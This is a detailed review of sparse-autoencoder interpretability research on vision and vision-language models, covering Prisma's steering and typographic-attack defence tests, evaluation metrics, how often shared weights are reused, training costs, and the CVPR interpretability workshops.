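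Joseph and colleagues compared the SAE features with CLIP's own neurons, here the coordinates of the residual stream. A quarter of the features (about 12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50. That is one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons, so the SAE provides more options mainly because it has so many features. Steering 12,000 random directions would show whether the learned features give access to more words than random directions do.

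The paper's more practical tests set unwanted features to zero. To find these features, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on images with and without an attribute such as blond hair, and selected those with a large difference. They then checked whether zeroing the selected features stopped CLIP from relying on that attribute.

On celebrity portraits, where CLIP had to classify gender without being misled by blond hair, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. All the published scores for that group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contains 180 portraits, which would make the gain six portraits. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61%. Allowing some loss of accuracy in the other groups raised the two scores to 86.67% and 36.6%.

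These results come from the best layer, and the researchers chose the best SAE for each layer and task, so someone applying the method to a new problem should expect weaker results at first. But removing the same kind of coordinates from the original CLIP vector almost never helped, so the SAE did separate the unwanted attribute better.

Joseph and colleagues also tried to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, such as the "iPod" note on the apple. They made attacked copies of ordinary photographs, selected 495 features that responded much more to the copies, and set them to zero. The comparison is with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that puts a learned token before the class name in the caption. The table gives the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly:

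| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, the SAE method beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one percentage point. Combining the two gives the best result on the third dataset. This works because Defense-Prefix changes the caption, while the SAE method changes how the model processes the image. Removing the 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points.

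The defence is the strongest evidence in the paper that the SAE features can be useful, because it has a measured benefit, a measured drawback and an alternative method to compare it with.

### Stevens and colleagues' tests on birds and beaches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on both CLIP and DINOv2. Each SAE has 24,576 features, half as many as Prisma's, and learned from 100 million patch vectors at layer 11. The paper specifies the preprocessing, which subtracted the average vector and scaled every vector to length 1.

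In their experiments, a user selects some patches in a photograph, looks at the features most active there, and guesses what they represent. The user then suppresses one feature and checks whether the output changes as it should if the guess is right.

For a photograph of a blue jay, the selected feature seemed to represent blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing a feature for dark neck markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which lacks those markings.

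These results are more informative than a wrong answer alone. Randomly damaging a model can also change its prediction, but is unlikely to change it to the species that differs in exactly the expected way.

Another test used DINOv2 with a small classifier that labels each patch. When the researchers suppressed a "sand" feature across a whole beach photograph, the labels for the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those for other areas stayed nearly the same. Suppressing a "car" feature in another scene removed the labels for all the cars but also for a van, so the name "car" was evidently a little too narrow.

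The paper mainly presents individual examples, which readers can try in online demonstrations. It doesn't give the share of features or photographs for which its predictions were correct. The researchers also chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the resulting features. This is a sensible way to find interpretable features, but it makes the examples weaker evidence of how often an SAE finds them without such tuning.

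Stevens and colleagues also compared CLIP with DINOv2. They found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The closest match to the Brazil feature in DINOv2 responded most strongly to lamps. They concluded that learning from captions gives CLIP cultural and abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks.

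This is plausible, since captions often name countries and events. But a concept missing from one DINOv2 dictionary might still be present in DINOv2. It could be spread over several features, or be too rare in ImageNet for the SAE to learn. A linear classifier trained directly on DINOv2's vectors to recognise Brazilian scenes would better test whether the concept is absent.

The weights are available as well as the code. The Hugging Face page for *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* lists three models that cite the paper, including the DINOv2 SAE.

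### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

Looking at examples is impractical for 49,152 features. Mateusz Pach and colleagues therefore introduced the Monosemanticity Score, which automatically estimates whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. A separate image encoder measures how similar each pair of images is, and a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly.

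Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two cat photographs and 0.1 on a photograph of a lawn. The cats have a similarity of 0.7, and each cat has a similarity of 0.1 with the lawn. Multiplying the activations gives the pairs weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the weighted average similarity is

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 0.59

If the second cat were a banana, the score would be much lower.

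Pach and colleagues checked the score against a large user study and published the participants' answers as a benchmark. They found that SAE features were considerably more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and that sparser and wider SAEs did best. They also steered LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, by changing SAE features in the image encoder alone.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on patch tokens, using three designs, three encoders and three datasets. Their Monosemanticity Scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for the SAEs Pach and colleagues trained on whole-image vectors.

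Chiaburu and colleagues also adapted the autointerpretability score from language research. One model captions each square of a 4-by-4 grid over each image. A language model receives the captions for five images, along with the feature's activations, and generates a tentative description of what the feature represents. It then uses that description to predict the activations on ten more images, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

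The two scores disagree about which SAEs are best. These are averages over the nine SAEs of each design:

| SAE design | Share of features active | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is left of the vector. It produced by far the sparsest SAEs, which scored best on autointerpretability and worst on monosemanticity. Pach and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparser SAEs were more monosemantic.

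The way the pairs are averaged might explain the conflict. In the example above, dividing by the total weight gives 0.59 no matter how many other images leave the feature inactive. Dividing by the number of pairs would give 0.19 for the three images and about 0.0001 after adding 97 images with no activation, so sparse features would score low just because they are sparse. This is only a guess, but it would fit the very low values and their decline with sparsity for every encoder and dataset.

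The SAEs tested also differ from those in the shared suites. The ReLU versions activate half their dictionary on a typical patch, while even Prisma's high L0 of 500 to 2,000 is only 1% to 4% of its dictionary. The low scores are therefore more a reason for caution about the method than evidence about the quality of the published weights.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that all 27 SAEs reconstructed their inputs well, with explained variance between 89% and 99%. But most of the quality measures hardly correlated with one another, so a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others.

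Their own measure also needs more testing. In a study with 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the study covered only two features and 14 usable images. Captions also omit visual details, so a feature for a subtle texture may get a low score because the captions don't mention the texture.

### Overcomplete and the problem of repeated runs

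Thomas Fel's Overcomplete is an open library for training and evaluating many kinds of dictionary on vision models. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that its "sparsity" measure is the share of active features, so a higher value means a *less* sparse SAE. Anyone who compares SAEs by this number without checking its definition will rank them in the wrong order.

Fel and colleagues also worked on the problem that two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Their archetypal SAEs keep each feature's direction close to a weighted average of real activation vectors, which limits how much the dictionary can vary between training runs. The group later trained a 32,000-feature dictionary on DINOv2.

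The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, which Fel co-wrote, shows that when the same SAE was trained repeatedly from different random starting points, its features varied considerably, although the ones that were active most often stayed consistent.

A shared suite helps because everyone who downloads it studies the same feature 6,909. But a discovery about a rare feature may apply only to that training run. Publishing two or three runs of each SAE would let users check.

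### Beyond CLIP and the first DINO

Prisma's two encoders date from 2021, and the quality of SAEs on one encoder may not predict their quality on another. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) trained 60 SAEs on five Base-sized vision transformers with the same ImageNet images and scored them on seven measures. The choice of encoder explained over 60% of the variation on five measures, and over 90% on three of those. The SAE's settings mattered more than the encoder only for reconstruction error.

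Masked Autoencoder, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, differed most clearly from the others. Its SAE features formed no spatial patterns beyond chance, while those of the other four encoders did. Researchers who work only with CLIP could easily mistake a property of CLIP for a property of vision SAEs in general.

Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error and how well performance on later tasks was preserved diverged across encoders, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Monosemanticity didn't predict success at telling similar classes apart. For example, a feature that always responds to birds is consistent, but it can't separate a gray kingbird from a tropical one.

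*ViSAEBench* released all 60 SAEs along with its evaluation code, which makes it the closest thing to a common standard. Researchers have also trained SAEs on newer encoders for their own purposes. *SPG* (2026), a method for finding defects in images, needed separate SAEs for DINOv3, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SigLIP (an image-text encoder from Google). DINOv3 gave the best results in one of *SPG*'s two main comparisons and the most accurate outlines in the other, so a well-documented DINOv3 suite would be useful in practice.

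Users should check the licence of the code and the weights separately, because permission to use one may not cover the other. ImageNet's own terms limit its images to non-commercial research and education. The main releases compare as follows:

| Release | Encoders and layers | Contents | Training data | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Scope | CLIP ViT-L/14, eight layers | 8 SAEs with 65,536 features | 1.2 billion tokens per SAE | Preliminary look at consistency by layer |
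| Prisma | CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO Base, many layers | Over 80 SAEs and transcoders with 49,152 features | ImageNet-1k, one pass | L0 and cross-entropy recovered; steering and attack tests in a separate paper |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, layer 11 | SAEs with 24,576 features, code and demonstrations | ImageNet-1k, 100 million patch vectors | Individual interventions on birds and scenes |
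| Overcomplete | Chosen by the user | Code for training and scoring dictionaries | Chosen by the user | Measures of sparsity and dictionary structure |
| Gohil and colleagues | Five ViT-Base encoders | 60 SAEs and an evaluation library | ImageNet-1k | Seven measures, compared across encoders |

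## Do researchers reuse the shared libraries and weights?

Researchers seem to cite the shared vision SAEs more often than they download them. In a sample of six papers from June 2025 to November 2026, every group trained at least one SAE or transcoder of its own, and only one also used SAEs that another team had published.

A researcher can use someone else's release in four ways: cite it, copy its training recipe, run its code, or load its trained weights. A citation shows only that the researcher knew about the release. Copying the recipe saves a few decisions, such as which layer to use, and running the code saves programming. Loading the weights also saves training, but it ties the researcher to the model, layer, token type and training images that someone else chose.

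### Labelling the features in Prisma's SAEs

The group that used published weights was Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), whose *Contrastive Semantic Projection* aims to improve the automatic labelling of features. Most methods label a feature using the images that activate it most strongly, but those images may have several things in common. If nearly every photograph of a spider web also shows a spider, a feature for webs can get the label "spider".

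Their method pairs each top image with a similar image that barely activates the feature, such as an insect without a web. It then subtracts what the two have in common. If p and n are the CLIP vectors of the two images, each scaled to length 1, the adjusted vector is

v = p − γ(p · n)n

At γ = 1, this removes p's entire component along n. The method sums the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images that activate the feature strongly, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the sum.

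To test the method, the researchers downloaded two Prisma SAEs for layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/32, one ReLU and one Top-K, and took the 200 features with the highest average activation from each to label. For feature 17170 of the Top-K SAE, older methods produced the label "spider" or "garden spider", while the new one produced "spider web". The researchers then generated images from each label, and the "spider web" images activated the feature much more strongly.

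Prisma's weights suited this experiment because the researchers only needed an SAE to test on, and it did not have to come from a particular layer or training set. Anyone can download the same SAE and check feature 17170.

The experiment also provided an independent comparison of the two SAEs. Images generated from the new method's labels activated the Top-K features at 57% of their maximum on average, compared with 35% for the ReLU features. The gap was 20 to 25 percentage points for every labelling method tested. The Top-K features may score higher because they are clearer, or because the ReLU SAE has more extreme maximum values.

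This reuse is not fully independent, however, because Sebastian Lapuschkin co-authored both Prisma and *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. The group also trained two SAEs of its own, one for a different CLIP model and one for a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions.

### The other five papers

In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new SAE design but copied part of the PatchSAE setup. They used the same CLIP model and layer as Lim and colleagues and also trained on ImageNet. A Top-K SAE fixes the number of active features, but their design uses a function called sparsemax to let that number vary from image to image. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from all the features' scores and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.65,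 0.35 and 0, which leaves two active features, while scores of 2, 0.6 and 0.1 leave only one.

*Beyond Interpretability* trained its SAEs with shared code, but the code was EleutherAI's library, which came from language research. It then strengthened the features already active in an image, which raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12 percentage points without labelled examples.

The remaining three papers cite the Prisma team's work on steering CLIP, but their researchers trained their own dictionaries:

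- Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an SAE to limit how much CLIP's features change during further training.
- Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, edited an image's vector so that it keeps mainly what a caption mentions.
- Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that read text in images.

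| Paper | Image encoders | Use of earlier releases | Trained for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Interpretability*, June 2025 | Three sizes of CLIP | Runs EleutherAI's code for language models; cites PatchSAE and the Prisma team | Separate CLS-token SAEs for each dataset |
| Bouanani and colleagues, April 2026 | Three CLIP models, one for skin lesions | Loads two trained Prisma SAEs | Two CLS-token SAEs |
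| Wang and colleagues, April 2026 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Copies PatchSAE's layer and training images | SAEs of several designs |
| Morelli and colleagues, May 2026 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Cites the Prisma team | A Top-K SAE on the final output |
| Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026 | Five image-text models trained by the group | Cites the Prisma team; reuses a way of naming features from Rao and colleagues | Top-K SAEs for its own models |
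| Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026 | Five CLIP models and the encoders of three larger systems | Cites the Prisma team | Transcoders with a separate encoder for each head |

This is a convenience sample from searches for recent preprints, and it includes Bouanani and colleagues because they used Prisma's weights, so one in six is not an estimate of how common reuse is. The sample also favours people who invent methods, since a student who loads a published SAE for a course project or blog post usually doesn't write a paper about it. Code reuse is particularly easy to miss because researchers can copy a few functions without mentioning it.

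### Why researchers train their own

The most basic reason not to reuse a published SAE is that it fits only the model it was trained on. Mahajan and colleagues trained their five image-text models themselves, on 12 million captioned images, so nobody could have already published SAEs for them. They also ran a controlled experiment on pictures of coloured, distorted digits, using a CLIP model whose output had only 18 numbers. Their SAE for that model had exactly 26 features, one for each possible property, so Prisma's dictionaries of 49,152 features would have been no use.

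Even a modified copy of the same model can be too different. Morelli and colleagues trained an SAE on the original CLIP ViT-B/16 and then applied it to versions that had received further training on ImageNet:

| Version of CLIP | Variance the SAE fails to explain | Original features still active |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary further training | 128% | 19% |
| Weights averaged with the original | 65% | 43% |
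| Training with a penalty on any change in the output | 23% | 67% |
| Training with the SAE-based penalty | 25% | 78% |

At 128%, the SAE does worse than a baseline that returns the average vector for every image. A researcher who downloads an SAE for CLIP and applies it to a specialised version of the model may therefore get meaningless features. This depends on how the specialised version was trained, since both penalties in the last two rows kept the SAE's reconstructions accurate.

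But Morelli and colleagues may not have needed a new SAE for the original model. Rao and colleagues had already trained one on the output of CLIP ViT-B/16 in 2024, and it might have worked as a starting point, even though its training images came from a different collection.

An SAE's training images matter as well as the model. In *Beyond Interpretability*, the SAEs learned from the same kind of images that CLIP later classified, such as birds or small everyday objects. If an SAE reconstructs an image badly, strengthening its features can push CLIP toward the wrong answer. The method therefore measures the reconstruction error for each image and leaves CLIP unchanged when the error is too high.

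Researchers also retrain SAEs when comparing designs, because training every design on the same data makes the comparison fairer. If Wang and colleagues had downloaded PatchSAE and the new design had done better, the cause might have been a longer training run or a better learning rate. Chiaburu and colleagues trained their own SAEs for similar reasons, as did Gohil and colleagues.

Liu, Ye and colleagues needed a design that no shared suite included. An ordinary transcoder for an attention layer combines the outputs of all the heads before extracting features, so a feature usually can't be traced to one head. Their version has a separate encoder for each head. To test whether this helped, they also trained ordinary transcoders with the same data, random seed and number of features.

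The ordinary transcoders reconstructed the layer's output better. Separate encoders were better for ranking heads by how much they contribute to text-reading errors, but only with one of two scores. That score rates a head by how similar the images that activate its features are. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.712 with the heads' measured effects using separate encoders, compared with 0.494 using the ordinary transcoders. The other score, based on how much a feature depends on the patches containing text, worked about equally well with both. The researchers kept everything else the same, so they could attribute the difference to the design.

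They also retrained the ViT-B/16 transcoders with two more random seeds. The three rankings of heads were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.989. A suite with one training run per layer doesn't allow this check.

### What does one SAE cost?

Training an SAE on a Base-sized vision transformer takes little compute. *Beyond Interpretability* reports a total of 8.74 billion operations per image for CLIP ViT-B/32 and an SAE with 3,072 features that reads only the CLS token. The SAE accounts for 14 million of these, and the rest come from running CLIP to produce the SAE's input.

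One pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs therefore takes

1.2 million × 8.74 billion ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁶ operations

A graphics processor would need about 35 minutes, assuming it sustains 5 trillion operations per second, which is modest for current hardware.

Prisma's SAEs have 16 times as many features, and the all-token versions process 50 tokens per image. The SAE therefore needs 800 times as much computation, or about 11.4 billion operations per image. CLIP adds 8.7 billion, for a total of 20.1 billion, and the whole pass takes about 80 minutes. At a rental price of $2 an hour, training one such SAE would cost less than $3. Training 80 of them one after another would take about four and a half days.

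These figures leave out the time spent loading and decoding the photographs, which can slow training considerably. They also assume a Top-K SAE, whose decoder processes only the few active features. The larger omission is the researcher's time. Mahajan and colleagues tried several dictionary sizes and learning rates before choosing an SAE, and each attempt required another training run.

Researchers who download an SAE have to match its developers' preprocessing and scaling. For a small model, checking this may take as long as training a new SAE. Because training is quick, researchers have good reason to retrain even when a suitable SAE already exists.

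Shared weights would save the most work for large models, but Prisma provides them only for Base-sized models. Mahajan and colleagues say that extending their method to models trained on billions of images is a challenge, probably because it requires much larger and more varied SAEs. They suggest using state-of-the-art SAEs and features for individual patches as a next step.

### Stars, dependent packages and downloads

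Public counts also measure interest, but not use in research. Snyk counted 179 GitHub stars for Prisma at about the end of 2024. A star is a bookmark, so many people who star a repository never install it, and others install it without starring it.

A count of dependent packages includes only projects that declare Prisma as a requirement, so it would miss a group that copies the code and changes it. The *saev* package, for example, began as a copy of Fry's code but does not need Fry's repository to run.

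Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users. An automated test may download a package every time a developer changes a line of code, and one researcher may download the same SAE on several machines. Counts for Prisma's packaged version would exclude everyone who installed it from the repository. Even an accurate count of users wouldn't show whether they ran one tutorial or based a year of research on the library.

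Methods sections are slower to read but more informative. They can show which SAE a group used, at which layer and for what purpose.

### Vision-language models need different tools

Much of the recent demand for tools comes from research on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a question and reply in text. A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model, and an experiment may need access to both, but Prisma's HookedViT covers only the image encoder.

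Prisma's published weights are also a poor fit for current VLMs. Liu, Ye and colleagues studied the image encoders in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. None of these encoders is CLIP ViT-B/32 or the original DINO, so the researchers had to train transcoders for all three.

The same problem affects code. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied why VLMs report objects that are not in the picture. They asked five models about objects that were absent from a photograph but often appear in similar scenes, such as a fork when the photograph showed a plate without one. The models wrongly answered "yes" in about 13% to 16% of cases.

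To find the parts responsible, the researchers used a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run is normal. The second adds enough random noise to the image's vectors to reduce the model to guessing. The third keeps the noise but restores one attention or MLP layer to its value from the normal run. The effect of that layer is

effect = score gap with the layer restored − score gap with noise

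where the score gap is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. If the gap is 4 in the normal run, 0 with noise and 1.5 after restoring one layer, that layer has an effect of 1.5, or 37.5% of the total.

This requires the code to know where the image's information enters the language model, and that differs between the four model families:

- **Qwen3-VL** inserts the image's vectors directly into the same sequence as the words.
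- **LLaVA and InternVL3** first pass them through a small trained network, the projector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.
- **Llama-3.2-Vision** uses cross-attention. Eight of its 40 layers let the words read from image vectors that are stored separately.

Code that adds noise to image tokens in the word sequence can't be used unchanged on Llama-3.2-Vision, because that model keeps its image vectors outside the sequence. Even when a model does put image tokens in the sequence, the code can look for them in the wrong place. Suppose a model places 500 image tokens after the fifth word token, but the code assumes they start at the first position. The code would add noise to part of the question and leave part of the image intact, but the experiment would still run and produce plausible numbers.

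Liu, Zhong and colleagues therefore wrote a common patching framework with an adapter for each of the four families. They couldn't study only the easiest model because they wanted to know whether different architectures produce these errors in the same way. The five models have 184 layers in total, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Testing all 368 parts on 1,000 questions takes 368,000 patched runs, all of which depend on the adapters.

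In all five models, some parts mainly supported correct answers, and others were more active when the model invented an object. Weakening the second group reduced these errors by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

Researchers already lacked suitable tools three years earlier. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* that existing methods for language models needed "considerable architectural changes" before they could work on images and text together. They adapted one of those methods to a single model, BLIP.

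### What Spectra standardises

Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *Spectra*, a library that provides the same commands for several VLMs. They presented it at ACL, a language research conference, in July 2026, about two months after the hallucination study appeared. The library supports activation patching and the analysis of attention patterns, and they demonstrated it on a counting task.

Spectra runs on top of Hugging Face's model code. A separate configuration for each published model handles the differences in architecture, so a researcher can write an experiment once and run it on different models. TransformerLens did the same for language models, and Prisma did for image encoders.

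The library supports Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA 1.5 and SmolVLM. It would have only partly helped Liu, Zhong and colleagues, who used Qwen3-VL but also InternVL3, Llama-3.2-Vision and a newer version of LLaVA, none of which is on the list. The model with the most unusual design would still have needed its own adapter.

Neo and colleagues describe earlier VLM tools as limited to basic probing and saving of internal values. That description fits VLM-Lens, a toolkit introduced in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*. VLM-Lens can extract the output of any layer from 16 VLMs and more than 30 variants of them, a much wider range than Spectra's. A researcher can use these outputs to test whether a layer contains information about colour, for example, but would also need to change them to test whether the model uses that information.

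The description is less fair to the general libraries, since NNsight can change internal values in VLMs too and TransformerLens 3.0 supports LLaVA. But TransformerLens still needs an adapter for every new architecture, and *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits which models researchers can study with it.

MURANO, a framework for experiments on language models, combines the two approaches. It uses NNsight to access internal values and another library, nnterp, to give matching parts the same names in different models. Even with nnterp's standard names, researchers still have to handle each VLM's way of feeding in images.

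Researchers have also begun to publish trained weights for VLMs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how features in one layer influence those in later layers. The researchers checked the circuits by steering features and patching values, and released their code and models. Other groups can use these to repeat the experiments on the same VLMs, but a new VLM will need its own transcoders.

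## How did workshops bring vision and interpretability researchers together?

In 2024, the likely users of the new vision tools belonged to two groups that had little contact. AI safety researchers knew mechanistic interpretability but mostly applied it to language models, while computer vision researchers knew the image models but usually worked under the heading of explainable AI. Sonia Joseph presented Prisma to the safety researchers in a forum post in March 2024. In June 2025, CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for the vision researchers.

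### Was vision research "crucial"?

When Joseph wrote the launch post, Sora, Gemini and Claude 3, which all handle images or video, had just come out. Joseph expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to be multimodal too, and therefore called building up research on non-language models "crucial for safety and alignment". Joseph offered readers a Discord server, a long list of open problems and mentoring, and encouraged them to share unfinished results.

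One commenter thought vision was a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to the word "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. Many countries may eventually need fusion plants, the commenter said by analogy, but there is little point in studying how to build them abroad before anyone has a working one at home. The commenter thought methods that worked for language would probably work for images too, so researchers should first show that they worked for something.

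Much of the disagreement was about what counts as useful. A defender of the project replied that interpretability aims to explain how models work and need not improve their performance. The objector wanted it to outperform existing methods on at least one specific task, even if only in an artificial test. By that standard, the defence against typographic attacks that Joseph and colleagues tested in 2025 was a narrow success.

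Another commenter argued that image research could help with language, because image models may be easier to study. They are much smaller than comparably impressive language models, and researchers know the ideal output for some of them. An image autoencoder, for example, compresses a picture and restores it, so its output should match its input. But nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should give to each possible next word, so a researcher can see that a component makes a word more likely, but not whether it does so by the right amount.

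The same commenter suspected that language gives researchers too many ready-made concepts. Researchers look for the circuit that identifies indirect objects because grammar has a name for them, and they may miss useful categories that have no name. People have fewer established terms for the parts of an image, so researchers working on vision would have to learn to handle unnamed concepts sooner.

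These arguments apply better to image research in general than to the first version of Prisma. The commenter was thinking mostly of autoencoders and image generators, while Prisma supported classifiers and CLIP, whose labels and captions reintroduce the ready-made concepts.

Joseph replied that language might be a special case of vision, much as school algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. Words already divide the world into units that people understand. A future AI might have sensors that detect things human language has no words for, as bees see ultraviolet light. Joseph thought that DINO, which learns without captions, might have fewer human biases than CLIP but be harder to interpret.

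In the reply, Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed to be made precise. Joseph also accepted most of the original objection and said it might change how the project was presented.

Nobody in the discussion tested whether findings about images carry over to language. The Circuits project gives the idea some support, since its approach was applied first to images and then to language, but by 2024 vision research was mostly borrowing from language research.

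### What the two communities didn't know about each other

Joseph spent the summer of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders for vision in the MATS training programme, then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as a visiting researcher. The later post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* was meant to explain each group's work to the other.

Most people at FAIR were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, although a few followed it closely. Research on SAEs had developed largely on the safety forums, which vision researchers had little reason to read. FAIR had its own interpretability research and was known for its work on images and video. Joseph wrote the post primarily for readers close to FAIR, with more scepticism about circuits than a forum post would have had.

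Safety researchers tended to treat other kinds of models as simple extensions of language models. Joseph considered this a mistake and called their multimodal research underdeveloped. They made little use of CLIP's shared space for images and captions, which TEXTSPAN and CLIP-Dissect rely on. Joseph also wanted researchers to apply TEXTSPAN to language, and knew of no work that connected its descriptions with the attention patterns found in language models.

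Vision researchers had also found ways to get text labels for encoders that learn without captions, such as DINO:

- **Train a new text encoder.** The image encoder stays fixed while a text encoder learns to match its vectors. This can be expensive, but it doesn't depend on CLIP.
- **Train an adapter.** A small network learns to convert DINO's vectors into CLIP's, so that CLIP's captions can describe them. This is cheaper, but the labels inherit CLIP's biases.
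- **Convert the internal contributions.** A method by Balasubramanian and colleagues maps what individual parts of the encoder add to the output into CLIP's space, so each part can get its own description.

The two groups also used different vocabulary. Joseph suspected that some studies credited SAEs with resolving superposition when the SAEs had instead dealt with "mixed selectivity", where a neuron represents different things at different levels of activation. A forum reader asked what the term meant.

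The post gives one person's impression of one laboratory and one training programme. The separation was also incomplete, since Joseph thanked both Neel Nanda and Yossi Gandelsman, the vision researcher behind TEXTSPAN, for continuing discussions. The 2025 Prisma paper by Joseph and colleagues had authors from Meta, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, where researchers had long worked on explainable AI.

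### The workshop at CVPR 2025

The CVPR workshop *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* lists eight organisers, led by Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT. According to their funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support small projects, they came from MIT, Berkeley, Northeastern, Oxford and Adobe.

They gave the vision community different reasons from those Joseph had given the safety forum, and the proposal does not mention artificial general intelligence. It argues that vision models became harder to understand and trust when researchers stopped designing visual features by hand and began training large networks. Understanding the models' mechanisms could help researchers find bias, correct failures and reuse parts of a trained model for new tasks.

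The organisers also thought interpretability research had concentrated on language because companies routinely deal with safety when they develop large language models, so language researchers were already close to the subject. The organisers expected safety concerns to reach vision too as more products included it.

The organizers' claim that theirs was the first such workshop at a vision conference depends on distinguishing mechanistic interpretability from explainable AI. They wrote that other workshops did not focus on the computation inside vision models, and contrasted their approach with "black-box" explanations. This is a little unfair to the older field. Network Dissection, the first work listed in the proposal's references, had examined individual neurons in 2017, and concept relevance propagation traces a prediction through a model's internal units.

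The organisers mostly came from groups that already did this kind of research. Rott Shaham and Joanna Materzyńska worked in Antonio Torralba's lab at MIT, Rohit Gandikota was David Bau's student, and Gandelsman and Amil Dravid were students of Alexei Efros. Torralba and Bau were invited speakers, and Efros was to join a panel. Organisers or invited speakers were lead authors of nine of the 21 works the proposal cites.

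Joseph, who came from outside these groups, was responsible for the practical tutorial, which used Prisma. It had a 50-minute morning slot, while most invited talks had half an hour. The tutorial gave vision researchers who had never read the forum post a chance to learn about the library at their own conference.

Nanda also gave $1,500 for extras such as a dinner for speakers, organisers and other prominent researchers, according to *Neel Nanda*, Manifund's page listing the projects Nanda has funded through the site. Nanda wanted mechanistic interpretability to become a thriving academic field, and argued that workshops at leading conferences help people form connections and start collaborations, and introduce junior researchers to senior ones.

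Nanda also noted that the workshop would happen without the grant, so the grant cannot explain why vision researchers began to meet. The same page lists $13,000 for TransformerLens and $6,800 for SAELens and related projects, but no grant for Prisma.

### Short papers, published papers and Prisma

The MIV workshop's call for papers offered two tracks. The first was for new work that would appear in the official proceedings, with a limit of four pages plus an appendix. The second allowed eight pages and was open to papers that had already appeared elsewhere. Researchers could therefore present a long SAE study at the workshop and still publish it at a larger conference.

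The organisers accepted 25 papers and chose seven for talks. They have not published attendance or submission figures, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

It is safer to describe Prisma as a paper presented at the workshop than as a proceedings paper. Its team gave one of the seven talks, and the organisers listed the paper with those intended for the proceedings. But it is not among the 11 papers in the official list, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), from the Computer Vision Foundation (CVF), which publishes the conference's papers.

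The follow-up workshop in 2026 also has 11 papers in its official list, CVF's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026). Going by their titles, the two sets covered these models:

| Model studied | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 2 | 4 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 1 |
| Model combining images and text | 3 | 1 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 1 |
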